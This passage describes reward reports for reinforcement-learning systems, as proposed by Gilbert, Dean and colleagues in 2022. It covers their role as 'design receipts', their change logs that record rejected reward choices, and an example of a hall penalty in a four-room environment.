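These details would let an engineer reproduce the vector, but not understand why someone chose that objective. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) propose a document for this purpose in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*. It would describe a reinforcement-learning system's goal, how its developers measure success, how it might fail and when they should review it. They had recommendation systems, self-driving cars and power grids in mind. They call the reports "design receipts" because people harmed by a system could use them to trace the harm to a particular decision.

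In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert et al. (2022) regard the change log as the main difference between reward reports and other machine learning documentation. The log records when developers updated the system and why. Gilbert et al. also want developers to record the features and rewards they rejected. An engineer who found a hall penalty of 0.5 in the four-room code might think it too weak and double it. A log that included rejected versions would show them that a penalty of 1 had made the study as attractive as the kitchen.
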